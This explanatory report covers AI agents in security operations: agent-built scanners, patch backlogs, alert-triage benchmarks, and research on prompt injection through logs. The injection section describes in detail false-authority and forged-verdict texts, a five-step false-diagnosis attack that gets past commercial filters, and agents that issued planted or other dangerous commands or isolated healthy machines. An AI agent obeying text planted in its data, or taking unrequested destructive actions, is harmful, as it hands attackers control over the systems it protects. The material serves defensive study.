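The serious flaw would have let one customer subscribe to another customer's live updates. The agent flagged it at 2:14 a.m. and had a fix and four tests ready by 7:45. Beeri, the founder, reviewed and merged the fix by 8:15, and another agent deployed it at 9:00. Beeri acknowledges that the CSO agent cannot recognise breaches of business rules, does not check cloud or network settings, and would probably miss a new type of attack.

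agent.ceo's *The Cyborgenic CSO* (2026) describes what seems to be the same agent quite differently. Here it found 14 high-severity vulnerabilities in a single night, and its scope includes cloud and firewall settings. Three of the 14 were missing login checks on internal addresses, although Beeri rates most flaws of this kind as low. The company also says that the agent patched 11 of the 14 before anyone woke up. But the agent saved those patches to its own branch, a separate copy of the code, and the company advises against letting such an agent deploy to production. The patches presumably still had to go through the normal release process.

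Beeri's account is more believable because it is more modest and states limits. It suggests that an agent can do useful routine checks for a very small company that would otherwise have nobody to do them. Neither account includes an outside check of what the agent missed.

### Who maintains a tool that an agent wrote?

Agents have made building security tools much faster. Anthropic's team had a prototype of CLUE in a day. Cloudflare started with about 450 lines of written instructions for an agent and had its scanner for 128 repositories about six weeks later. Mythos Preview helped build and adapt the harness.

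Staff who are not engineers can also build security tools with coding agents. A compliance officer who wants to know every morning whether all customer databases have encrypted backups can describe the check in ordinary language and have an agent write the program.

The main benefit is that the tool fits the organisation. A commercial scanner has no information on which of a company's services face the internet or which team owns them, while Cloudflare's agents look this up in the company's internal records. Cyberhaven built an agent that reviews engineers' design documents for security threats as soon as they are ready. Cyberhaven says every design now gets a review, which it could not manage by hand, but does not say how good the reviews are.

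The drawback is easier to overlook. When Cloudflare's harness runs inside a container, which isolates a program from the rest of the machine, its test environment silently fails to start unless someone turns off two of the container's protections. Cloudflare describes turning them off as a one-line fix. An engineer can decide whether that is acceptable on a machine used only for testing, but a compliance officer who gets the same line from a coding agent would probably accept it because it makes the tool work.

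Such tools can also fail without anyone noticing. Cloudflare found that a model provider's error message sometimes arrived as ordinary text, so the harness recorded a failed scan as a successful one with no findings. Its engineers added a check for this, and the harness now repeats any hunt that finds nothing. Someone without their experience might take the empty report to mean that there were no vulnerabilities.

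A working tool still needs upkeep. Cloudflare's agents have filed 25,472 requests for missing tools or test machines, and a person has to provide many of these. Model providers change their models, and Cloudflare keeps a repository for testing changes to its instructions. It also connected a pattern scanner that its agents never used in a month. Cloudflare has security engineers to handle this work, but if the only person who understands a home-made compliance tool leaves, an organisation may keep relying on reports that nobody can check.

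Before such a tool runs on a schedule, an engineer should read its code and limit its permissions. The team can also plant a known flaw from time to time to see whether the tool still reports it.

### When findings arrive faster than fixes

Anthropic's public counts for open-source software show how far repairs lag behind. The figures for 22 May come from *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard* (Coopersmith, 2026), as do the later ones.

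| | 22 May 2026 | 2 November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Known to be patched | 97 | 629 |
| Reported, with no known patch | 1,499 | 4,458 |

In May, Anthropic said the number of patches was low because many reports were still within the usual 90 days before publication, some fixes went uncounted, and maintainers had too much to do. The 90-day period no longer explains why the oldest reports lack patches. Even if all 629 patches belonged to the reports sent by 22 May, about 60% of those reports would still have no known patch more than five months later. The exact share is uncertain because Anthropic has since removed duplicates from its totals, according to its *About this dashboard* (2026).

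Anthropic also said in May that a serious bug takes two weeks on average to patch. That average presumably covers only the 75 bugs that maintainers had already patched, out of the 530 serious ones Anthropic had reported.

The security expert Bruce Schneier found the low number of patches suspicious. In *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update* (2026), he objects that Anthropic withholds the details of its findings and asks the public to trust it. Anthropic does publish a digital fingerprint of each finding, so that outsiders can later check that it has not changed the details. Until it releases those details, outsiders cannot tell how serious the unpatched findings are.

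Maintainers may be overloaded, or they may not think the reports are urgent. Curl's experience suggests both. Most of the 45 November reports were minor, and 11 of the bugs were still unfixed when Stenberg wrote about them. Earlier in the year, the volume of reports had so exhausted the maintainers that they refused all vulnerability reports for July. Stenberg describes the relief as almost immediate in *What the bliss taught us* (2026). The October release then had to fix 22 vulnerabilities, including curl's first high-severity one since 2023, as Stenberg announced in *Twenty-two pending curl vulnerabilities* (2026).

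An organisation with paid staff can keep up better. Mozilla fixed 423 security bugs in April, compared with 20 to 30 in a typical month of 2025, but more than 100 people contributed code and many worked long days.

Having agents write the fixes helps only partly, because someone still has to test and review them. Cloudflare let a model write its own patches, and a few that went out fixed the bug but broke something else. Cloudflare says some security teams now aim to install a fix within two hours of a vulnerability becoming public. A team whose tests take a day can meet that target only by skipping the tests.

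Blocking attacks on a flaw can give engineers time to fix it. *Introducing context-aware vulnerability discovery and remediation with Cloudflare Managed Defense*, by Sanderson, Crisp and colleagues, describes a service Cloudflare sells for this purpose. The service ranks flaws partly by how much traffic reaches the vulnerable code, and proposes firewall rules to block dangerous requests until engineers repair it. Blocking works only for flaws that an attacker reaches through web traffic.

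The backlog is also dangerous if stolen, because a finding with a working test gives an attacker most of what they need. A team that can fix ten bugs a week gains little from a nightly scan that adds fifty, unless the ranking reliably puts the worst ones first. It may do better to scan the whole codebase occasionally and check each new change as it comes in, which Mozilla plans to do. Developers can then fix a bug before it reaches users, while they still remember the code.

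## How often does an agent dismiss a real attack?

In one of the few tests to directly measure how often agents dismiss attacks, agents built in five common ways closed 40% to 70% of the alerts that came from an attack. A sixth design, which the researchers built in response, closed 3%. Nearly all the attack alerts came from one noisy kind of activity, so neither result predicts what would happen in a working SOC.

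### ALERT-BENCH: an agent that has to find its own evidence

In *From Investigation Failures to Reliable SOC Agents*, Tsegai, Kantchelian and colleagues (2026) built the test, ALERT-BENCH, from a public set of enterprise logs in which the attack events are labelled. They replayed four days of these logs through Wazuh, an open-source SIEM, whose detection rules raised alerts as they would on a live network.

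The agent received one alert at a time, with no other information. It could search for related alerts, follow a user name or network address through the records, count alerts over a period, and look for unusual spikes. Then it had to close the alert or escalate it. The agent had to decide what to look for, as an analyst does, whereas some other benchmarks provide the relevant file.

The sample contained 1,247 alerts, 225 from the attack and 1,022 harmless. All five agents used GPT-4.1, an OpenAI model from April 2025, and had the same search tools, but they organised the work differently. Some of the counts below are calculated from the paper's published rates and totals.

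| Approach | How it works | Attack alerts closed (of 225) | Harmless alerts escalated (of 1,022) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct-Prompt | Up to three searches, then a decision | 91 (40%) | 1 |
| ReAct | Up to five searches, each chosen in light of the last result | 116 (52%) | 15 |
| Self-Consistency | Three separate ReAct investigations and a majority vote | 122 (54%) | 3 |
| Self-Refine | An investigation, then self-criticism and a revised decision | 115 (51%) | 65 |
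| Chain-of-Verification | An investigation, then checking questions that the model answers itself | 158 (70%) | 69 |

The simplest approach did best. Chain-of-Verification used more than six times as much text per alert as Direct-Prompt and missed the most attacks.

Most of the misses were avoidable, because 199 of the 225 attack alerts were escalated by at least one of the five agents.

### Why the agents closed attack alerts

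Tsegai and colleagues went through the records of all 6,235 investigations and found three recurring problems.

Four of the five agents closed at least 88% of attack alerts when their searches found nothing. ReAct closed 98.6% of attack alerts in that case, compared with 30.3% when at least one search returned a record. A search can come back empty because the agent chose the wrong hour or search term, but none of the five designs checked whether the agent had looked in enough places.

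The agents closed 1,148 alerts without having retrieved a single record. This habit is easy to overlook because 937 of those closures were correct, but the other 211 alerts were attacks, about a third of all the attacks missed. Some of these alerts may have been harder to investigate, so the lack of records may not have caused every error. However, on the 120 attack alerts for which both Direct-Prompt and ReAct found records, they escalated similar numbers, 85 and 79 respectively. ReAct did worse overall largely because it more often found no records.

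**Self-review.** Self-Refine and Chain-of-Verification both ask the model to check its own decision while its earlier reasoning is still in front of it. This did more harm than good:

| | Decisions repaired | Decisions broken | Attack alerts caught, before and after review | Harmless alerts escalated, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-Refine | 16 | 79 | 116 → 110 | 8 → 65 |
| Chain-of-Verification | 25 | 132 | 121 → 67 | 16 → 69 |

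Self-Refine changed its verdict 95 times. In 74 of those cases, it had retrieved no new records and had only reinterpreted the evidence it already had. Having an agent double-check its verdict in this way therefore does not make it safer.

Agents should investigate more thoroughly before closing an alert than before escalating one, because a closed alert may never be reviewed again. Yet the five agents ran about as many searches before closing an alert as before escalating one, and four of them had found fewer records when they closed it. This overlaps with the problem of empty searches, since an agent that finds nothing tends to close the alert.

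### AIDA: a proposal, a challenge and a judge

The researchers designed a sixth agent to correct these problems. They call it AIDA, for Adversarial Investigation and Dialectical Analysis. It splits the work between three roles, each played by the same model with different instructions:

1. The Strategist reads the alert and requests up to five searches. An ordinary program runs them and stores the results in a ledger that the agents can add to but not alter. The ledger distinguishes a search that found nothing from one that failed to run.
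2. The Strategist must then commit to a proposed decision and cite the ledger entries that support it.
3. The Adversary receives the proposal and the evidence, but not the Strategist's private reasoning. It looks for evidence that contradicts the proposal and for missing evidence that could change it.
4. The Judge weighs both sides. It needs concrete evidence of malicious activity to escalate. To close, it needs a positive reason to think the activity harmless, or an investigation complete enough to justify closing. If important evidence is missing, it can order another round, up to a total of three.

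In one case, the alert was for a successful login to a mail server. The Strategist found seven logins to the same account within three minutes and proposed escalating because this seemed too fast for a person. The Adversary replied that no logins had failed or come from outside the network, and that a mail program reconnecting would look the same. The Judge correctly closed the alert.

AIDA closed 7 of the 225 alerts about real attacks, or 3.1%. It escalated 18.4% of all alerts, and 12 of those it escalated were harmless. It ran an average of 4.8 searches before closing an alert and 2.3 before escalating one.

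### Where the improvement came from

The debate between the agents, AIDA's most distinctive feature, does not explain the fall in missed attacks. The Judge overruled the Strategist 31 times in the 1,247 investigations, and each time the Strategist had proposed to escalate a harmless alert. The Judge never ordered a second round and never escalated an attack that the Strategist had proposed to close, so the Strategist's proposals alone would have missed the same seven attack alerts.

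A smaller experiment supports the same conclusion. Tsegai and colleagues removed roles one at a time and tested each version on 300 of the alerts, 54 of them from the attack. The counts follow from the rates they report.

| Version | Attack alerts closed (of 54) | Harmless alerts escalated (of 246) | Tokens per alert |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strategist alone | 4 | 5 | 6,737 |
| Strategist and Adversary | 3 | 9 | 14,589 |
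| Strategist and Judge | 2 | 4 | 15,383 |
| All three | 4 | 1 | 36,988 |

The full version missed as many attacks as the Strategist alone and used over five times as much text, but it made four fewer needless escalations. With so few alerts, chance could explain most of these differences. The clearest effect was a drop in accuracy when the Adversary made the final decision instead of the Judge.

The Strategist's instructions probably account for much of the improvement in missed attacks. They say that missing an attack is far worse than escalating needlessly, that a search that finds nothing is not evidence that the activity is harmless, and that the text of the alert may be the only sign of an attack when the attack is a scan. A SOC could add such instructions to a single agent with little effort. But they suit this test unusually well, because almost all its attack alerts came from scans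 and the researchers had adjusted the instructions using 170 other alerts from the same four days.

### What the rates would mean at 10,000 alerts a day

In the test, 18% of alerts came from an attack. The share is far lower in most SOCs, so the same error rates would have different consequences there. The figures below apply the test's error rates to a hypothetical SOC that receives 10,000 alerts a day, 10 of them caused by attacks.

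| Per day | Direct-Prompt | AIDA |
|---|---|---|
| Real alerts closed | 4 | 0.3 |
| Real alerts escalated | 6 | 9.7 |
| Harmless alerts escalated | about 10 | about 117 |
| Share of escalated alerts that are real | 38% | 8% |

Direct-Prompt would close four real alerts a day, and AIDA about one every three days. But with AIDA, analysts would read about 127 alerts a day instead of 16. At ten minutes each, that is 21 hours of work instead of less than three. The model would cost about $1,090 a day for AIDA and $160 for Direct-Prompt, at the prices Tsegai and colleagues report.

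AIDA would escalate only 1.3% of alerts in this SOC. The 18.4% in the test mostly reflects how many of the alerts came from the attack.

Overall accuracy, like eSentire's agreement figure, is a poor guide to how often an agent dismisses a real attack, because an agent that closed every alert would score 99.9%, higher than AIDA's 98.8%.

The error rates may not carry over to another organisation. The estimate of ten needless escalations a day for Direct-Prompt is based on a single mistake in the test, so the true number could easily be close to zero or above 50. Over 40% of the harmless alerts were successful logins to a mail server, which another SOC might not treat as alerts. A network where administrators often use the same tools as intruders would probably produce more errors of both kinds.

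### How little variety there was in the attack

Of the 225 attack alerts, 126 came from guessing the names of directories on a web server and 94 from scanning for weaknesses in WordPress, the website software. Of the other five, three came from scanning for other services and two from privilege escalation, in which an intruder gains administrator rights.

All 220 web alerts came from two detection rules for failed web requests, and no harmless alert in the sample came from either rule. A playbook that escalated everything from those two rules and closed everything else would have missed five attack alerts and escalated no harmless ones. AIDA missed seven attack alerts and escalated 12 harmless ones. Nobody could have chosen that playbook without already knowing which alerts were attacks, and ordinary visitors to a busy public website also cause failed requests. Still, we can't tell from this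 sample whether an agent investigates well or just treats failed web requests as suspicious.

AIDA did much worse outside the web alerts, closing all three service-scanning alerts and one of the two for privilege escalation. Five alerts are too few to support a conclusion, and Tsegai and colleagues draw none. Three of AIDA's seven misses had log lines that differed from harmless ones only in the time and process number, so the line alone could not have shown whether the activity was an attack.

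Missing an alert also doesn't always mean missing the attack. The directory scan set off 126 alerts, and an analyst could have discovered it from any one of them, so an agent that closed 40% of them would not have hidden the scan. An intruder who gains administrator rights may set off only one alert, if any, and closing it could hide the most serious part of the attack. The test has almost no data on these most serious misses, though it has plenty on the ones that matter least.

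The researchers also ran AIDA on a second scenario from the same collection, with a more varied attack that included password cracking and data theft. It caught 19 of 20 attack alerts and escalated two harmless ones. It missed the remaining attack alert because it again had too little evidence. The Strategist searched for a web address that appeared only once in the logs and found only the original alert, and the other two agents accepted its conclusion. The researchers did not run the five simpler agents on this scenario.

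GPT-4.1 is old by the standards of late 2026, and a newer model might miss fewer attacks. The choice of model matters. With the small open model Qwen3.5 9B, AIDA matched its GPT-4.1 results on the 300 alerts, but with Llama 3.1 8B, a model of similar size, it caught only 5 of the 54 attack alerts.

### Tests in which models are too suspicious

Other researchers have found that models also raise false alarms. Anand, Kantchelian and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking and Exploring the Capabilities of LLMs for Attack Investigations*, tested five leading models on system logs from 51 scenarios, some with an attack and some without. The models did well at spotting stolen data, but in the other tasks they often reported harmless activity as an attack. Unusual file names and bursts of activity seemed to cause these mistakes.

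The difference in set-up probably explains much of the contrast. Anand and colleagues gave the models the relevant log lines, often thousands of them, and almost any log of that length contains something odd. The agents in ALERT-BENCH had to search, and they closed alerts when they found nothing. A model's caution in one set-up is therefore weak evidence of how it will behave in another.

*Towards Agentic Investigation of Security Alerts* (Eilertsen, Mavroeidis and Grov, 2026) compared the same models with and without searching. The experiment used half an hour of logs that included a password-guessing attack on a web server, half an hour without one, and an invented alert that read only "Suspicious behaviour". Four small models each judged both periods 100 times, and could answer "uncertain".

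With only the alert and a short statistical summary, no model recognised the attack in any run, and the models labelled it harmless in about a third of their answers. When they could query the logs, they recognised it in 81% to 100% of runs and labelled it harmless in at most 4%. All the runs used the same attack, so the results show how consistent the models are, not how many different attacks they would catch.

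GPT-5-mini recognised the attack every time but answered "uncertain" in all 100 harmless runs. An agent like that saves no work, because a person still has to examine every harmless alert.

### REFINE: keeping up with changing standards

Even a well-tested agent can become unreliable as the organisation changes. An analyst may need to investigate connections to a known malicious address one month but not the next, because the firewall now blocks them. New software also produces unfamiliar alerts. *REFINE* (Chen, Long and Wang, 2026) describes a way to update the agent's instructions as these changes happen. Two of the three authors work at Baidu, the Chinese internet company, and their data come from the SOC of a large enterprise.

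REFINE keeps the instructions for judging one kind of alert in a document called a skill. A model writes the first version after reading 100 past alerts and the analysts' decisions on them. It then tries the skill on small batches, studies the errors, starting with missed threats, and revises the text. REFINE picks the most accurate version that misses none of the threats among the 100 past alerts. If no version meets that requirement, people continue to handle every alert.

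The zero-miss rule prevents REFINE from accepting a skill that misses real threats, even if the skill is more accurate overall. In one run, a new rule about trusted software raised accuracy from 56% to 86%, but the agent then dismissed two of the eight real threats. REFINE kept revising until it had a skill that was 91% accurate and caught all eight.

Chen and colleagues then tested the skills on 150 later alerts of each kind. The table gives averages over three runs, calculated from their published rates.

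| Kind of alert | Real threats closed | Harmless alerts closed |
|---|---|---|
| Phishing | 0 of 66 | 34% |
| Suspicious programs on a computer | about 12 of 60 | 76% |
| Possible password theft from memory | 0 of 19 | 47% |
| Contact with an attacker's server | 0 of 5 | 98% |

The agent had missed no threats in the past, but it later dismissed about one in five threats involving suspicious programs. Chen and colleagues point out that it caught 81% of these threats with REFINE, compared with 49% and 58% with two rival methods for improving instructions. But the same model caught 77% with no skill, so REFINE's advantage was about two threats in 60.

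The perfect scores are also less reliable where there were few threats. An agent that misses one threat in three on average would still catch all five in the last row about 13% of the time.

The result for password theft shows how such an agent goes out of date. The skill was 91% accurate on the past alerts but 54% accurate on the later ones. Almost 88% of the later harmless alerts came from programs absent from the earlier alerts, such as newly installed security software. The agent escalated many of these, which took up analysts' time but did not cause it to miss any threats. An agent instructed to tend to close unfamiliar alerts could make the more dangerous mistake of dismissing a real attack.

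REFINE counts an alert as a threat only if the analysts escalated it. If they have been wrongly closing one kind of attack, the agent will learn to close it too. Chen and colleagues also assume that nobody manipulates the alerts. The misses in ALERT-BENCH also happened without an attacker planting text to mislead the agent.

### Why wrongly closed alerts go unnoticed

Analysts notice needless escalations because they read every one, but an alert that the agent wrongly closes leaves the queue. The team may learn of that mistake only when the attacker does something more visible, such as encrypting files. Analysts' complaints are therefore mostly about needless escalations, and a team that adjusts its agent only in response to them will push it towards closing more alerts.

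REFINE spot-checks the alerts that the agent has closed. Either a single missed threat or a marked drop in accuracy triggers a new round of training on the latest alerts.

Random checks find very little when real attacks are rare. Suppose analysts in the SOC with 10,000 alerts a day recheck 100 closed alerts daily, which takes about 17 hours of work. That is about 1% of the closed alerts, so they would find about one in every hundred missed attacks. With AIDA's error rate, they would find one roughly every ten months. With Direct-Prompt, which closes 40% of real alerts, they would find one about every 25 days and would have about a 30% chance of finding none in a month. These figures assume that the analysts recognise every attack they recheck, but in the Microsoft trial almost half of those who saw a wrong all-clear agreed with it.

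## Can an attacker mislead the agent through the data it reads?

Attackers can mislead an agent by writing text into the logs and alerts it reads. Some models follow instructions in that text or treat it as reliable evidence. Recent models mostly ignore crude commands, but text that blends in with the rest of the log works more often, and filters sold to stop prompt injection often miss it.

### Why logs contain the attacker's own words

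An attacker can get instructions to an agent more easily through logs than through a web page, which the agent has to open first. When someone requests a page, the server records the address they asked for and the name their browser gives, and the visitor can replace both with any text. The same is true of the username in a failed login, the domain name in a lookup and the contents of a form. SOCs keep these values because they show what an intruder tried. Pandey and Bhujang (2026), in *Poisoning the Watchtower*, point out that a single request can carry both the attack and the text meant to hide it.

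Attackers can also put text into other records the agent reads. When a user's input makes an application fail, the application often copies that input into the error message. In cloud storage, whoever uploads a file chooses its name, which then appears in the access log. *Agentic Cloud Decoys* (2026) adds that decoys, the fake files defenders set out to attract intruders, increase this risk because an intruder who writes to a decoy can expect a defender to read the result.

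The text can also come from outside the company's systems. *Architecting the Secure AI-SOC* (Gazani, Kounoupidis and colleagues, 2026) describes how an attacker could submit a malicious address to a public threat list and plant text in its description. The text has no effect until an alert involving that address causes the SIEM to look it up.

### The Watchtower experiment

Pandey and Bhujang measured how often planted text changes a model's judgement. They used GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model from 2024, and generated artificial logs of attacks such as password guessing and SQL injection, in which an attacker inserts commands into a database query. Each test had 200 logs, 80 harmless and 120 malicious. Every malicious log had planted text in one field that an outsider could write to.

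The model had to label each log, summarise it or recommend a response. Pandey and Bhujang tried four kinds of text:

- **Override:** an order to disregard earlier instructions.
- **False authority:** a claim that someone senior in the security team has approved the activity.
- **Forged structure:** an imitation of the markers around a log entry, or of a finished verdict, so that the case looks closed.
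- **Disguise:** an instruction made to look like encoded data.

They tested each combination with no defence and with three simple ones. The first marks every field and warns the model that its contents are data. The second adds a filter that removes suspicious phrases. The third marks the fields and restricts the model's answer to a few fixed options.

Disguised text never worked. Overrides never worked in labelling, and succeeded in at most 15% of summaries and 9% of recommendations. The other two kinds were much more effective:

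| Task and planted text | No defence | Fields marked | Marked and filtered | Marked, answers restricted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Label, false authority | 68% | 15% | 22% | 33% |
| Label, forged structure | 17% | 17% | 22% | 16% |
| Summary, false authority | 49% | 44% | 35% | 24% |
| Summary, forged structure | 96% | 75% | 27% | 38% |
| Recommendation, false authority | 34% | 11% | 21% | 20% |
| Recommendation, forged structure | 39% | 37% | 8% | 10% |
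| Average over all four kinds of text | 26.6% | 17.3% | 13.2% | 11.8% |

The margin of error on the main rates is seven to nine percentage points either way, so many of the smaller differences could be chance, but the drop from 96% to 27% is too large to be chance.

The averages understate the risk because half of the attacks they include rarely worked, and a sensible attacker would not use those. For false authority and forged structure alone, the average falls from 51% with no defence to 24% with restricted answers or 23% with the phrase filter. Pandey and Bhujang did not test the two defences together.

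### Why summaries fail and restricted answers help only partly

Planted text can influence more of a model's choices when it summarises a log than when it only labels one, because a summary also requires it to choose which details matter, what to leave out and how certain to sound. With no defence, forged structure caused 96% of the model's summaries to omit the attack, play it down or conclude that nobody needed to act, and an analyst who reads only the summary cannot see what is missing.

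Pandey and Bhujang report that none of those summaries explicitly labelled the log harmless, so a program that searches for such labels would miss them all. Their count may be wrong, because the one example they quote calls the log "benign". They also define success more broadly for summaries than for labels, which accounts for some of the gap between the two tasks.

Restricting the model's answers controls the form of its output, but the model still reads the planted text before answering. "Harmless" must also remain an option, since most alerts are harmless. In labelling, attacks using false authority succeeded more often with restricted answers (33%) than with marked fields alone (15%). Pandey and Bhujang suggest that having few options makes the model more likely to label doubtful cases "harmless", but they did not test this explanation.

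The experiments used one small model, artificial logs and single entries. They did not test whether one poisoned line can distort a summary of a whole night's logs, which is closer to what an agent would write. The model also had no tools, so it could not look for contradicting evidence or do any damage itself.

### Newer models, and agents that can act

Findings about prompt injection go out of date quickly. Pandey and Bhujang's simulated analyst, built from earlier research, predicted that overrides would succeed 92% of the time in undefended labelling, but the real rate was zero.

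*LogJack* (Shah, 2026) tested eight models in April 2026 as agents that find and fix faults in cloud systems. These agents read much the same logs as a SOC agent and could also issue commands. Shah planted commands in 32 logs and error reports, tested each model five times on each one, and intercepted every command the agents issued so that none took effect. The last column shows how often a model tried something dangerous when the material contained no planted text.

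| Model | Issued the planted command | Issued it when told only to investigate and report | Issued a dangerous command with nothing planted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 86.2% | 30.0% | 44% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 53.8% | 1.9% | 2% |
| GPT-4o | 52.5% | 0% | 2% |
| Qwen3 Coder Next | 33.1% | 0.6% | 0% |
| Devstral 2 123B | 15.6% | 0% | 4% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 11.9% | 0% | 0% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 8.8% | 0.6% | 18% |
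| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0% | 0% | 0% |

The choice of model greatly affected the results, and so did one sentence telling the agent not to carry out fixes. Even Claude Sonnet 4.6, which never issued a planted command, issued some other dangerous command in 19.4% of the poisoned trials. It never did so on the clean material.

Gemini 2.5 Pro once recognised a planted command as suspicious but still issued part of it. It removed the part that would have sent data to an outsider and kept the part that would have changed a live setting. The exact percentages are less reliable than the ranking because Shah worked alone, wrote all the planted text by hand and identified dangerous commands by pattern matching.

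In *OpenSec*, Barnes (2026) had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 3 and DeepSeek 3.2 each respond to 40 simulated intrusions, with tools to isolate machines, block domains and reset accounts. Planted text that openly tried to override the agent's instructions succeeded in 0% to 7% of cases, while planted text written to fit the incident succeeded in 15% to 25%. Barnes counts a success whenever a tool call contains a name that the agent could only have found in the planted text. That would include a harmless search for the name, so the rates may overstate the damage.

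All four agents were also too quick to act. In 45% to 82.5% of incidents they took at least one wrong containment step, such as isolating a healthy machine. An attacker might therefore want the agent to raise a false alarm and shut down a working server, which could hurt the company more than a missed alert.

Attacks succeed less often in general tests. In *AgentDyn* (2026), overrides succeeded at most 0.5% of the time against GPT-5-mini, GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, and attacks written for the particular task succeeded 2.1% to 5.6% of the time. Those agents did everyday work, not log analysis. A SOC agent has a harder job because it must treat the contents of a log as evidence while ignoring any instructions in it.

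### Planting a false explanation

The planted text does not have to look like an instruction. Pasquini, Kornaropoulos and colleagues, in *When AIOps Become “AI Oops”*, attack agents that run IT systems by giving them a plausible but wrong diagnosis. The attack needs no login and no knowledge of the agent:

1. The attacker probes the company's public website to learn what software it runs.
2. The attacker sends faulty requests that cause errors, and includes text that blames the errors on a particular component and proposes a fix. The application records the text in its logs.
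3. The attacker causes enough further errors to raise an alert, which starts the agent.
4. The agent finds the planted diagnosis and adopts the fix, for example a return to an older software version with a known security hole.
5. The attacker breaks in through that hole.

The agent is still doing its job of finding a cause and a remedy. Pasquini and colleagues report that the method got past prompt-injection filters from Microsoft and Meta. They also design the false remedy to look reasonable to an engineer, so human approval does not guarantee safety. They tested GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, and newer models may check a diagnosis more carefully. But a model trained to refuse suspicious commands may not recognise a bad diagnosis as an attack.

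### An assistant that read its own poisoned logs

OpenClaw is an open-source AI assistant that can read its owner's messages and run commands on a computer. Eye Security's *Log Poisoning in OpenClaw* (2026) describes how the security company's staff asked the assistant to help troubleshoot its own faulty installation. The assistant read its logs to find the problem, and the staff noticed that the logs contained text from outside sources.

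When a connection failed early, OpenClaw recorded two unfiltered values from the caller, with room for almost 14,800 characters. Anyone who could reach the assistant over the internet could insert text this way without logging in, and Eye Security found more than 10,000 installations that seemed reachable.

The company then planted instructions in the log and asked the assistant to investigate a fault. The assistant read the planted text, refused to follow it and warned of a possible prompt injection. Eye Security never got it to follow the instructions reliably. The maintainers fixed the flaw in version 2026.2.13, and the advisory in GitLab's *GHSA-g27f-9qjv-22pm* (2026) rates its severity as low, at 3.1 out of 10. An attack works only if the owner later has a model read the logs and the model follows the planted text. Shah's results suggest that models vary greatly in how likely they are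 to do so.

Another OpenClaw advisory from April, GitLab's *GHSA-gfmx-pph7-g46x* (2026), describes a related fault in which output from background programs could end up in the system messages that the assistant treats as trusted. A warning that text is untrusted does not help if the software drops the warning when passing the text on.

### Can a company trust its own logs?

In *Zero risk isn't the job* (2026), Jason Clinton, Anthropic's deputy CISO, treats company logs as trusted. Clinton recommends asking what untrusted content an agent reads, meaning anything an attacker could plausibly write or alter. For an agent that helps Anthropic's staff handle incidents, Clinton's answer is "none". The agent reads only production logs and internal chat, so Clinton argues that an injection would require an insider or a compromised account.

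Pandey and Bhujang's threat model contradicts this for any log with fields that outsiders fill in. Their attacker has no account or network access and only sends traffic to a public service. Pasquini and colleagues make the same objection to earlier research on operations agents, which assumed that logs and measurements were trustworthy. Gazani and colleagues class raw logs as untrusted and the SIEM as only semi-trusted, because the SIEM can copy planted text into an alert and pass it to the model.

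Clinton could still be right about these logs. A record of which engineer released which version may contain nothing that an outsider wrote. Clinton also says the logs hold no personal data, so Anthropic evidently controls what goes into them and may also keep out visitors' input. But removing personal data would not necessarily remove a browser name or the web address a visitor requested, and Clinton does not say which fields the logs contain. Internal chat can also contain text from outsiders, such as when an engineer pastes in an error message or a customer's email.

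By Clinton's definition, "none" is correct only if no field contains text from outside, which would be unusual for the logs of a public service. The agent may still be low-risk because it could only read, post chat messages and draft documents. However, it later got another agent to write a code change. Clinton also accepts that injection attacks on current models succeed at a rate that is "not zero".

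A company can answer the question for its own systems by listing every field the agent reads and who can write to each one. The answer will differ between logs. The answer is clearly yes for Microsoft's phishing agent, because its whole job is to read mail from strangers.

### Filters on what the agent reads

Pattern filters, which look for known phrases, are fast, use little compute, and can cut off the very long entries that attackers use to overload a model. Gazani and colleagues planted 20 injections in alerts, and their pattern filter caught three. A second check, which used the model Gemma 3 12B to judge whether each alert contained an injection, caught 18. One of the two that got through made the model abandon its instructions.

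*Constrained-Action AI Remediation for SIEM/XDR via a NeMo-Guardrails Proxy* (Koutidis, Kekatos and colleagues, 2026) tested a similar check on 200 planted texts and 1,000 harmless log lines. The check raised detection from 25.0% with the bare model to 94.5% and wrongly blocked only one harmless line. However, 150 of the planted texts were requests from general collections of harmful prompts, which look out of place in a log, and the other 50 were disguised versions of such requests. The false approvals and forged verdicts that worked best in the Watchtower experiment look far more natural in a log, so a SOC should expect a lower detection rate.

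The check also raised the median delay from 0.31 seconds to 14.14 seconds on a single desktop-class machine. At that speed, the SOC with 10,000 alerts a day would need about 39 hours to process a day's alerts one at a time. When a small model selected the texts that needed the full check, the delay fell to 0.18 seconds, but detection fell to 58.0%.

Commercial filters did much worse in Shah's test. Microsoft's caught one of the 32 planted texts and Google's caught none, although both detected the same texts once Shah removed the surrounding log. Filters learn to recognize injections in isolation, but the timestamps and error codes in a log make them look like routine output. *Agents of Chaos* (2026), a survey of attacks on agents, concludes that filters may catch obvious instructions but miss indirect or paraphrased ones.

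How the system handles a blocked alert matters as much as the detection rate. If the filter discards the alert, an attacker can hide an intrusion by adding an obvious injection that the filter is certain to catch. Gazani and colleagues avoid this by raising a high-severity alert for every block, which is sensible because an instruction to an AI in a username field is good evidence of an attack.

### Removing or bypassing the attacker's text

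Pasquini and colleagues propose removing user-written text from the data before the agent reads it. In their tests, this stopped the attacks without making the agent worse at diagnosing faults. It works because an engineer rarely needs a visitor's exact words to find out why a server is failing. Security analysts often need that text because it can contain the attack itself. In an SQL injection, the attack is in the requested address, so an agent that never sees the address loses its main evidence. The method therefore suits IT maintenance better than alert triage.

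Another option is to have the model write a search program instead of reading the logs itself. *Parser-Free Querying of Security Logs* (Luo, Piet and Wagner, 2026) describes a system that gives a model the analyst's question and some sample log lines. The model writes code to search the complete log, and the code runs in an isolated environment without network access. On complex questions, the system's average error rate was 0.10, compared with 0.34 for scripts that people wrote quickly. The model sees only the sample, so most planted text never reaches it. But an attacker who fills the log with crafted lines could get one into the sample and influence the code, and a search that skips the attacker's address would look like any other. The system also only answers questions, so someone still has to judge what the results mean.

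### Limits on what the agent can do

Koutidis and colleagues also limit the model to a short list of actions, which includes blocking an address, stopping a process and disabling a user. An ordinary program checks the details and builds the command, so planted text cannot make the agent run a command the attacker wrote. The planted text can still influence which action the agent chooses and whom it targets. For example, an attacker could have the agent block an important customer or disable an administrator's account during an intrusion.

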